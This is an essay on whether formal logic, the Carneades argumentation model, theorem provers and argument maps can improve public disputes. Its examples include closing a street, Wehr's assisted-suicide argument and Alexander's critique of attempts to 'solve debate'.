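Suppose the audience accepts all the premises in a simpler version of the dispute. It gives the argument from the school a weight of 0.6, the argument from the narrow street 0.3, and the argument from the ambulances, on the other side, 0.5. Let the clear and convincing standard require a lead of more than 0.3:

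| Standard | What it requires | Should the city close Mill Street? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical validity | An argument for, and none against | Not shown |
| Preponderance of evidence | An argument for that outweighs every argument against | Shown, 0.6 to 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The same, with a large enough lead | Not shown |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The same again, and the weakest argument against is below a set weight | Not shown |

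As Walton and Gordon word it, the last requirement can let a prosecutor succeed because the defence has added an argument. Suppose the set weight is 0.2, the prosecutor's argument weighs 0.95 and the only defence argument weighs 0.6. The prosecutor's lead is large enough, but the prosecutor fails because the defence argument is above 0.2. If the defence then adds an argument weighing 0.1, the weakest defence argument is below 0.2 and the prosecutor succeeds. The wording may be a slip, since applying the test to the strongest defence argument would prevent this.

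Carneades does not add weights together. If the school and the narrowness of the street each had a weight of 0.4, they would lose to the ambulances at 0.5, even though many people would find the two reasons together more persuasive. Walton and Gordon have a good reason not to add weights, because arguments often overlap. If someone offers two English certificates as proof of speaking English, for example, adding their weights would count the same evidence twice. Walton and Gordon leave it to the audience to combine arguments and weigh the combination. But in their example of a parent deciding whether to take a child to the cinema or mow the lawn, they say that two reasons for the cinema "taken together" should win, and none of the four standards combines them.

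Carneades also uses Walton's schemes. In one example, Bob reasons that he should take a medicine because it would relieve his indigestion. Alice reads on the bottle that it can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut. This answers the critical question about side effects, and Carneades stops accepting Bob's conclusion. Alice has attacked the step from Bob's reasons to his conclusion, without denying that he has indigestion or that the medicine would treat it. Logicians call this undercutting.

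Carneades treats critical questions as either assumptions or exceptions. The person proposing a plan has to defend an assumption, such as that health is a legitimate value, as soon as anybody questions it. A side effect is an exception, so the critic has to supply evidence of it before it counts. Without this rule, a critic could block any plan by asking whether it might have side effects.

### Ten features of informal logic

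Walton and Gordon tested whether a computer model, Carneades, can capture informal logic. They collected ten features from the field's literature. Three concern structure: whether premises are linked or separate, whether one conclusion serves as a premise for another, and whether one premise supports several conclusions. Three more require a good argument's premises to be relevant, acceptable and sufficient. The remaining four are weighing reasons for and against, analysing real arguments, helping people construct new ones, and taking account of an audience.

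They report success with all of these except relevance. They propose treating an argument as relevant to a claim if a path in the diagram connects the two, but they had not built this. The proposal looks weak, because whoever draws the diagram decides where the paths go. A user could make the ten letters count as relevant to the closure of Mill Street just by connecting the two.

The score of nine out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because Walton and Gordon chose the features and judged their own program, and most of their examples are a few sentences long. In Carneades, what counts as "acceptable" depends on what the audience accepts, and what counts as "sufficient" depends on weights and a standard that someone must supply. Walton and Gordon acknowledge that the program cannot do informal logic automatically, without a user's judgment, but they write that it can help a user find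 implicit premises and ask suitable questions.

Selinger and Koszowy (2016), in *Considering Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, support the project but propose two further requirements. A model should define when one argument attacks another, which would connect it to Dung's theory, and it should come with a method for extracting arguments from ordinary text. They also found that Walton and Gordon's diagram of Alice's objection doesn't fit the mathematical definition of a Carneades diagram. The definition allows lines only between statements and arguments, but representing the objection requires a line from one argument to another, and the diagram includes one.

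### Wehr's objection

Wehr tried Carneades in August 2014 and considered it the existing program closest to his own, though only loosely related. It came with a single example, on European copyright law. One argument was that member states should recognize the same copyright exceptions, because researchers increasingly work in more than one country and differing exceptions hinder them. The argument against was that this would interfere with freedom of contract.

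Wehr saw little difference between the program's argument maps and ordinary prose, apart from the tree structure. The program did not require the conclusion to follow from the premises. An opponent could criticize an argument only by adding counterarguments until it *seemed* less sound. This matters to Wehr because he values formal logic for forcing an argument's weaknesses into the open.

The copyright example has more structure than he allows. Its argument in favour fits the practical reasoning scheme, with circumstances, an action, a goal and several values. A reader can therefore ask whether a less drastic law would help researchers as much, and the argument about freedom of contract is an answer to the scheme's question about side effects. Twardy's classroom experience is also evidence that a diagram can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in prose. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report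 on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, suggest that this is because people are bad at extracting arguments from prose, so they may fall back on rules of thumb prone to bias.

A defender of argument maps can add that a method exposes weaknesses only if people use it. Wehr found even his own proofs tedious and expected readers to rely on the English versions of the axioms, whereas a map is written in English from the start.

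But Wehr is right about one important difference. To reach his conclusion about blood donation, he had to assume that lifting the ban would not lead many more people to lie. On a map, that worry would come under side effects. Carneades would accept the argument for lifting the ban until a critic thought of the problem and found evidence for it. With the theorem prover, Wehr himself had to write the assumption down before anyone objected.

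He could have avoided it by assuming something cruder, such as "if the blood tests are reliable, Canada should lift the ban", and a prover would have accepted that. But a reader could at least see the crude premise and reject it. A map with a missing premise may look complete, especially to people who agree with it. If a dispute matters enough, the residents could draw the map first and write formulas only for the step they disagree on.

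## Disputed premises, different goals and the cost of formality

Suppose a theorem prover has confirmed the resident's argument, and she shows it to a neighbour who wants Mill Street to stay open. He agrees that the street runs past a school, and he finds no mistake in the four-line proof. But he is sure that the city should not close Mill Street, so he concludes that the general premise is false. His argument is valid too:

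- S(m)
- ¬C(m)
- Therefore ¬∀x(S(x) → C(x))

Both arguments depend on the fact that no interpretation makes ∀x(S(x) → C(x)), S(m) and ¬C(m) all true. Anyone who believes all three has to give one up, and the prover cannot determine which.

People who are less certain face the same choice. Suppose the neighbour was 90% confident in the general premise, 99% confident that the street runs past a school, and only 30% confident that the city should close the street. The premises' chances of being false add up to 11%, so he should be at least 89% confident in the conclusion. He could raise his confidence to that level, or leave it at 30% and lower his confidence in the general premise to 31% or less. If he accepted the general premise because it sounded reasonable, but has driven an ambulance down Mill Street for twenty years, he should probably doubt the premise.

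### What follows and what to believe

The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people often confuse logic with reasoning. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) describes reasoning as a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can mean dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. Logic is about which propositions follow from which. B always follows from A and A → B, but a person who believes both should not always come to believe B. If B is absurd, it is better to stop believing A or A → B.

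Some conclusions are also not worth believing. "Mill Street runs past a school" implies "Mill Street runs past a school or the mayor is a Martian", along with endlessly many similar statements. Harman says that people should not clutter their finite minds with them. He also thinks people can sometimes reasonably live with a contradiction in their beliefs. They may not have the time or ability to work out which belief is wrong, and can keep the contradiction isolated in the meantime. A theorem prover can't isolate it this way, since it can derive anything from contradictory premises.

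Harman himself thinks people should change their beliefs only for a reason, and then as little as possible, while trying to make them more coherent and leave less unexplained. This would support the neighbour if he had adopted the general premise recently and casually, but the resident if the premise explained many of his other opinions about traffic.

Other philosophers have looked for a rule that connects logic to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* begins with the simplest rule, that you ought to believe whatever your beliefs imply. John Broome objected that every belief implies itself, so by this rule you ought to hold every belief you already hold, however carelessly you formed it. The rule would also require you to believe consequences whose shortest proofs have more steps than the visible universe has protons.

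Hartry Field's weaker rule is, roughly, that if you accept that an argument is valid, you ought not to believe its premises without also believing its conclusion. The neighbour can obey this rule by rejecting a premise. But an author who believes every statement in her book, and also that the book contains a mistake, breaks the rule and still seems reasonable. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, concludes that no rule based on valid arguments has yet answered Harman, and proposes rules based on invalid ones.

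Harman's challenge is about what one person should believe, but some philosophers think logic's authority lies mainly in public discussion. On this view, people who assert something offer it for others to rely on, so they have to defend what follows from it or take it back. If the resident tells a public meeting that the city should close every street that runs past a school, a neighbour can ask about the High Street. The resident may privately leave the conflict unresolved, but she can't expect the meeting to rely on a premise that she won't apply. This is enough for Wehr's purposes, because his format records people's commitments without requiring anyone to change their mind.

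### The assisted-suicide argument

Wehr's most ambitious example is an argument that Canada should pass a law allowing doctors to help some terminally ill people end their lives. He imagines a typical future with the law and a typical future without it, and sorts the residents of Canada by how their lives would differ between the two. The proof combines them into five groups:

| Who is in the group | What Wehr assumes about the law's effect |
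|---|---|
| People harmed by a failure of the system, such as a careless misdiagnosis or worse palliative care | The safeguards are good enough that there are no such people |
| People whose lives would be about equally good either way | No significant effect |
| People whom somebody would coerce into suicide in one future but not the other | Gains and losses roughly cancel out |
| People who would benefit moderately from access, and people who would feel guilty for not choosing to die | The gains are at least as great as the losses |
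| People who suffer most without access, and people whose assisted suicide would be regrettable | The gains are greater than the losses |

The groups cover everyone, so the law's overall effect is good. Assumption 1 is the further premise that Canada should pass the law if its overall effect is good.

Readers have to use their own values to compare groups. According to the guide, one set of changes is better than another if you would rather have it happen to the same number of people chosen at random. Readers must therefore judge whether one group's gains outweigh another's losses, although the proof assigns no numbers to suffering.

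The assumption about the last group, Assumption 6, is the most important. Some of the people who suffer most without the law are too ill to end their lives unaided and have no friend willing to risk prosecution. On the other side are people who use the law without coercion or carelessness by their doctors, but whose deaths are still regrettable. Wehr calls an assisted suicide regrettable if learning some unknown fact about the person would have permanently changed the minds of at least about 20% of those who supported the application. He says Assumption 6 is often the main explicit disagreement between non-religious supporters and opponents of such laws.

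He suggests that a more detailed argument would split this assumption into claims about numbers and severity. Suppose the law would help 100 people in the worst situation and lead to 20 regrettable deaths. Readers should accept the assumption if they think a regrettable death is less than five times as bad as being denied help, and reject it if they think it is ten times as bad. Two opponents of the law could reject the assumption for different reasons, one expecting more regrettable deaths and the other considering each death worse.

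Wehr also asserts that the law is good for the people who want help to die and receive it without regret. He expects some religious readers to reject this, and places them outside the argument's intended audience. He is entitled to do that, since no argument can start from premises everybody shares. But those readers can vote, so the argument would not settle the matter for Canada even if it convinced everyone it was written for.

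People who think doctors should never help anyone to die, whatever the benefits, would have to reject Assumption 1, because it is the only premise that connects the law's effects to what Canada should do. Wehr says that anyone who doubts his use of probabilities should reject this assumption, but it also contains the moral view that the effects on people's lives are what matter.

One simplifying assumption is hard to defend. It implies that nobody who wants help to die is better off being refused. This ignores anyone who is refused and later glad of it, and so omits a harm of the law. A simplifying assumption should not bias the result, but this one favours Wehr's side. He admits that it is disputable and that it would be better to include these people in the comparisons.

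The conclusion that the law would be good for people overall has the same form as the assumptions about the groups, so a reader might ask what the work achieved. Wehr answers that the assumptions are much more specific, so they tell readers more about his opinions and are easier to criticize. The objections above support his answer, since each one addresses a specific part of the argument.

### Does finding the disagreement help?

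Wehr calls it progress when people trace a complicated dispute to a fundamental disagreement. That is certainly true if the disagreement is factual, since people who differ over the number of regrettable deaths could study the records from Oregon and the Netherlands, which Wehr says a more serious version of his argument would have to use. The records would not help if they differ over how bad such a death is.

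The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, promotes a similar idea without formulas, called the double crux. This is a question that would change either person's mind about the dispute if they turned out to be wrong about it. Scott Alexander gives an example in his Slate Star Codex post *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018). Alice opposes gun control but would support it if it lowered crime, while Bob supports it but would oppose it if it made crime worse. They can therefore ignore tyranny and mass shootings and talk only about crime. Alexander adds that many disputes have no double crux, because a decision such as how to vote can depend on a hundred small considerations.

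When people agree on the question and the evidence but still disagree, it is usually because they differ in moral outlook or in what they value most. Alexander thinks such differences are almost impossible to resolve, but that people who reach this point usually understand and respect each other.

These sources contain little evidence that finding the disagreement changes minds. Wehr says that formal logic made him temper his opinions, sometimes only for a while, but he was writing the arguments, not reading someone else's. Alexander's remark about respect is also based on his own impressions. *Better debates* (tsvibt, 2023) recommends that debates have facilitators who look for double cruxes, and assistants who check facts and map the argument, but it describes the whole list as "armchair speculation". Respect is worth having even if nobody changes their mind, but finding the disagreement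 might not always produce it. For example, a neighbour who learns that the resident considers slower ambulances an acceptable trade-off may respect her less.

### The case against trying to "solve debate"

Alexander also awards grants, and he turns down every project that promises to improve debate by adding structure. He has seen about a dozen of them fail, and he explained why in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He mainly criticizes argument maps, but his objections matter at least as much for formal proofs, which take more work.

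His main example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. People can argue endlessly about whether this is true, but even if it is, it does not follow that lockdowns are bad. To show that a specific lockdown was bad, someone would have to estimate its economic harm, all its other harms and all its benefits, and they would need a theory of how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Even then, a critic could object that lockdowns violate civil rights, whatever their harms and benefits.

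Wehr could agree with all of this. A prover would reject the inference from "lockdowns hurt the economy" to "lockdowns are bad", and he wants authors to write down the premises that Alexander lists. His assisted-suicide argument tries to do this for another policy, but he needed pages of definitions before he could state his assumptions about the groups, and he still left out the estimates of each group's size. The lockdown example therefore shows that such an argument takes a lot of work, but not that it is impossible.

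Alexander's next objection, which is harder to answer, is that disputes rarely depend on a false fact or a named fallacy, since most people who have to give up a false claim keep arguing on other grounds. He once took part in a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people trust a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves extremely fast, while others give more weight to the fact that things rarely change very quickly. Neither side was making a mistake that a map or a prover could find.

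An author could write those weights into the axioms, as Wehr did with the hair evidence. But he had 179 measured hairs, and nobody has a comparable sample of intelligence explosions, so each side would choose its own number and they would disagree about those instead. This might still help if the numbers were closer than people expected, or if one side could not accept the consequences of its own number.

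Alexander also thinks these tools have almost no potential users. In his view, people on the internet like to post things that embarrass their opponents, and an argument may follow, but hardly anyone sets out to have one. He includes himself, saying he likes to write that his opinion is right and finds answering objections frustrating. The history of Wehr's editor fits this view, since the only use Wehr records for it is a data-processing job.

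### Maps for people who are not arguing

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, which makes very large argument maps. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce replies that the long series of questions behind the lockdown claim is exactly what a good map should contain. (The AI Claude rewrote the reply to imitate Alexander's style.) The Society Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 sources.

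Joyce agrees that people fighting on social media don't want such a map. The map is for people who have to understand the dispute without taking part in it, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow. This is a good answer to the point about users. Similarly, a trial record is useful to an appeal court even if neither lawyer changed the other's mind.

The Diablo Canyon map took about 8,000 hours of research, or more than 80 minutes for each item, and the Society Library left it unfinished because the grant ran out. Joyce reports that AI now helps the organization build maps ten times as large. Joyce also says those who have asked for its help include a mediator, a senator and several technology companies, but gives no evidence that any of them made a better decision. Joyce concedes that a map will not persuade someone who does not want to change their mind.

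Andrea Gallagher made an earlier case for structure in *Why argument structure is important*, published on Arbital, a website for collaborative writing. Gallagher observes that blog posts are soon forgotten, discussion threads move on, and wikis don't show how their text developed, so none of them helps a group work towards a lasting answer to a difficult question. Gallagher wanted people to be able to define terms, mark their cruxes, and attach evidence to a claim, as well as evidence about the quality of that evidence. Votes alone would not be enough, because people vote for their own side.

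Eric Bruylent replied that such features were an optional bonus, and that it mattered more to give writers a reason to expect that good work would find readers. Gallagher partly agreed, and warned that writing and reading had to remain the enjoyable part. Gallagher also wrote that visual webs of information "have long been dreamt of and yet never succeeded". So Gallagher, while arguing for structure, already accepted much of what Alexander later said about users.

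Some of Alexander's readers defended a simpler tool, a whiteboard or a page of shared notes. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten, who has moderated debates, said that people can leave a topic more easily when they know the notes will preserve it, and can concede a point more safely when they can see how much of their case remains. These benefits are plausible, and keeping shared notes takes almost no effort.

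Another commenter warned that more structure can backfire. If a stranger presents a long chain of reasoning to a strange conclusion, most people assume it contains a mistake, even if they can't find one. This is often sensible, since a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises may be improbable even if every step is valid.

### What people want from an argument

The people who argue about Mill Street want different things. A road engineer may want to know whether closing the street would prevent injuries. A shopkeeper wants to persuade the council to keep it open. The council has to decide by Tuesday. A father who writes "Cars kill children" on the school's message board may mainly want the other parents to know he is on their side.

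A formal proof could help the engineer, and perhaps the council if the meeting were next year. The shopkeeper would do better with a short letter. More precision would weaken the father's case, because an exception for ambulances might look like wavering. Alexander explains at Slate Star Codex that people who insult their opponents know that insults refute nothing. They do it to show bystanders which opinions are acceptable, so calling their argument invalid misses the point. In 2018 he guessed that this described 90% of online discussion.

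Organizations that want better debates can have conflicting goals too. Braver Angels, an American group that brings political opponents together, could not agree on its main purpose, according to a former employee who commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Some people there wanted participants to see their opponents as human beings, while others wanted each side to try to change the other's mind. A format that exposes an argument's weakest premise might serve the second goal but harm the first.

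In psychology, Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposes that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. This would be useful to a species that depends on communication and is vulnerable to misinformation. It would also explain why reasoning so often leads people to worse beliefs and decisions. Mercier and Sperber say that people look for reasons to support a conclusion they already hold, even when they are only preparing to defend it, and prefer decisions that are easy to justify over better ones.

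If they are right, writing a formal proof alone is risky, because the author chooses the goal first, looks for axioms that lead to it, and can stop as soon as the prover finds a proof. Wehr found instead that looking for acceptable axioms made him less sure of his opinions. But he also designed his format so that other people would criticize the axioms, and they have a motive to find faults that the author would rather not see.

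Critics of the theory reply that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people now also use it for reflection and important decisions. The engineer can try to find out the truth about road injuries regardless of why reasoning evolved. Another criticism is that the case for the theory ignores the difference between an argument's content and its structure, although some studies look only at content and others at structure. A prover helps only with structure, so the difference matters here.

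A debate format may be able to use the wish to persuade instead of fighting it. A commenter on tsvibt's proposals suggested that two opponents each write up to 10,000 words, exchange drafts, and keep revising until neither wants to change anything, then publish the final versions side by side. Neither would try to convince the other, but both would have a reason to remove claims the other could easily refute. The commenter had not yet tried it.

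### Who does the work

Wehr stopped worrying about dishonest authors because he expected that only people who wanted the strongest possible argument would go to the trouble of writing a formal proof. He worried more about critics, who can waste an author's time with frivolous objections that take little effort to make.

Formal proof puts most of the work on whoever makes the case. If a council required formal proofs, the resident would have to write one to get Mill Street closed. Her neighbour could ask her to define "close", then "school", and the street would stay open while she answered. Such a requirement would favour the existing arrangement and anyone who could afford a specialist. Requiring the council to write the proof would be easier to justify, because the council has staff and can impose its decision on people who disagree.

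Alexander calls an unfair version of this an "isolated demand for rigor", which means holding an opponent to a standard that the speaker never applies to anything else. In one of his examples at Slate Star Codex, someone tells atheists they must prove that God does not exist, though nobody needs such a proof to disbelieve in Bigfoot. A neighbour does the same thing if he refuses to discuss Mill Street until the resident produces a machine-checked proof, but has no proof himself that the street should stay open.

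AI makes proofs easier to write, but it could shift the work to readers. A developer with a language model could send the council a valid argument with two hundred axioms, and residents would have a few weeks to find the false one. They could use a language model to look for it, but they would still have to decide for themselves which value assumptions to reject.

Having no rules also excludes people. A commenter on tsvibt's proposals, who had helped lead a small political party, found that the better speaker, or whoever is more willing to talk over the others, often wins free-flowing spoken debates. Written premises help quieter people because their objection to a premise stays on the page after the meeting ends.

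People can get much of this benefit without formulas. Wehr says that a few excellent lawyers and philosophers have come close to his ideal in ordinary language, and that the best short argument he had read about assisted suicide was the Supreme Court minority opinion in Sue Rodriguez's case. Few people can write that well, but most can number their premises and define their important terms. A council could reasonably ask both sides of a dispute over closing a street to do this.
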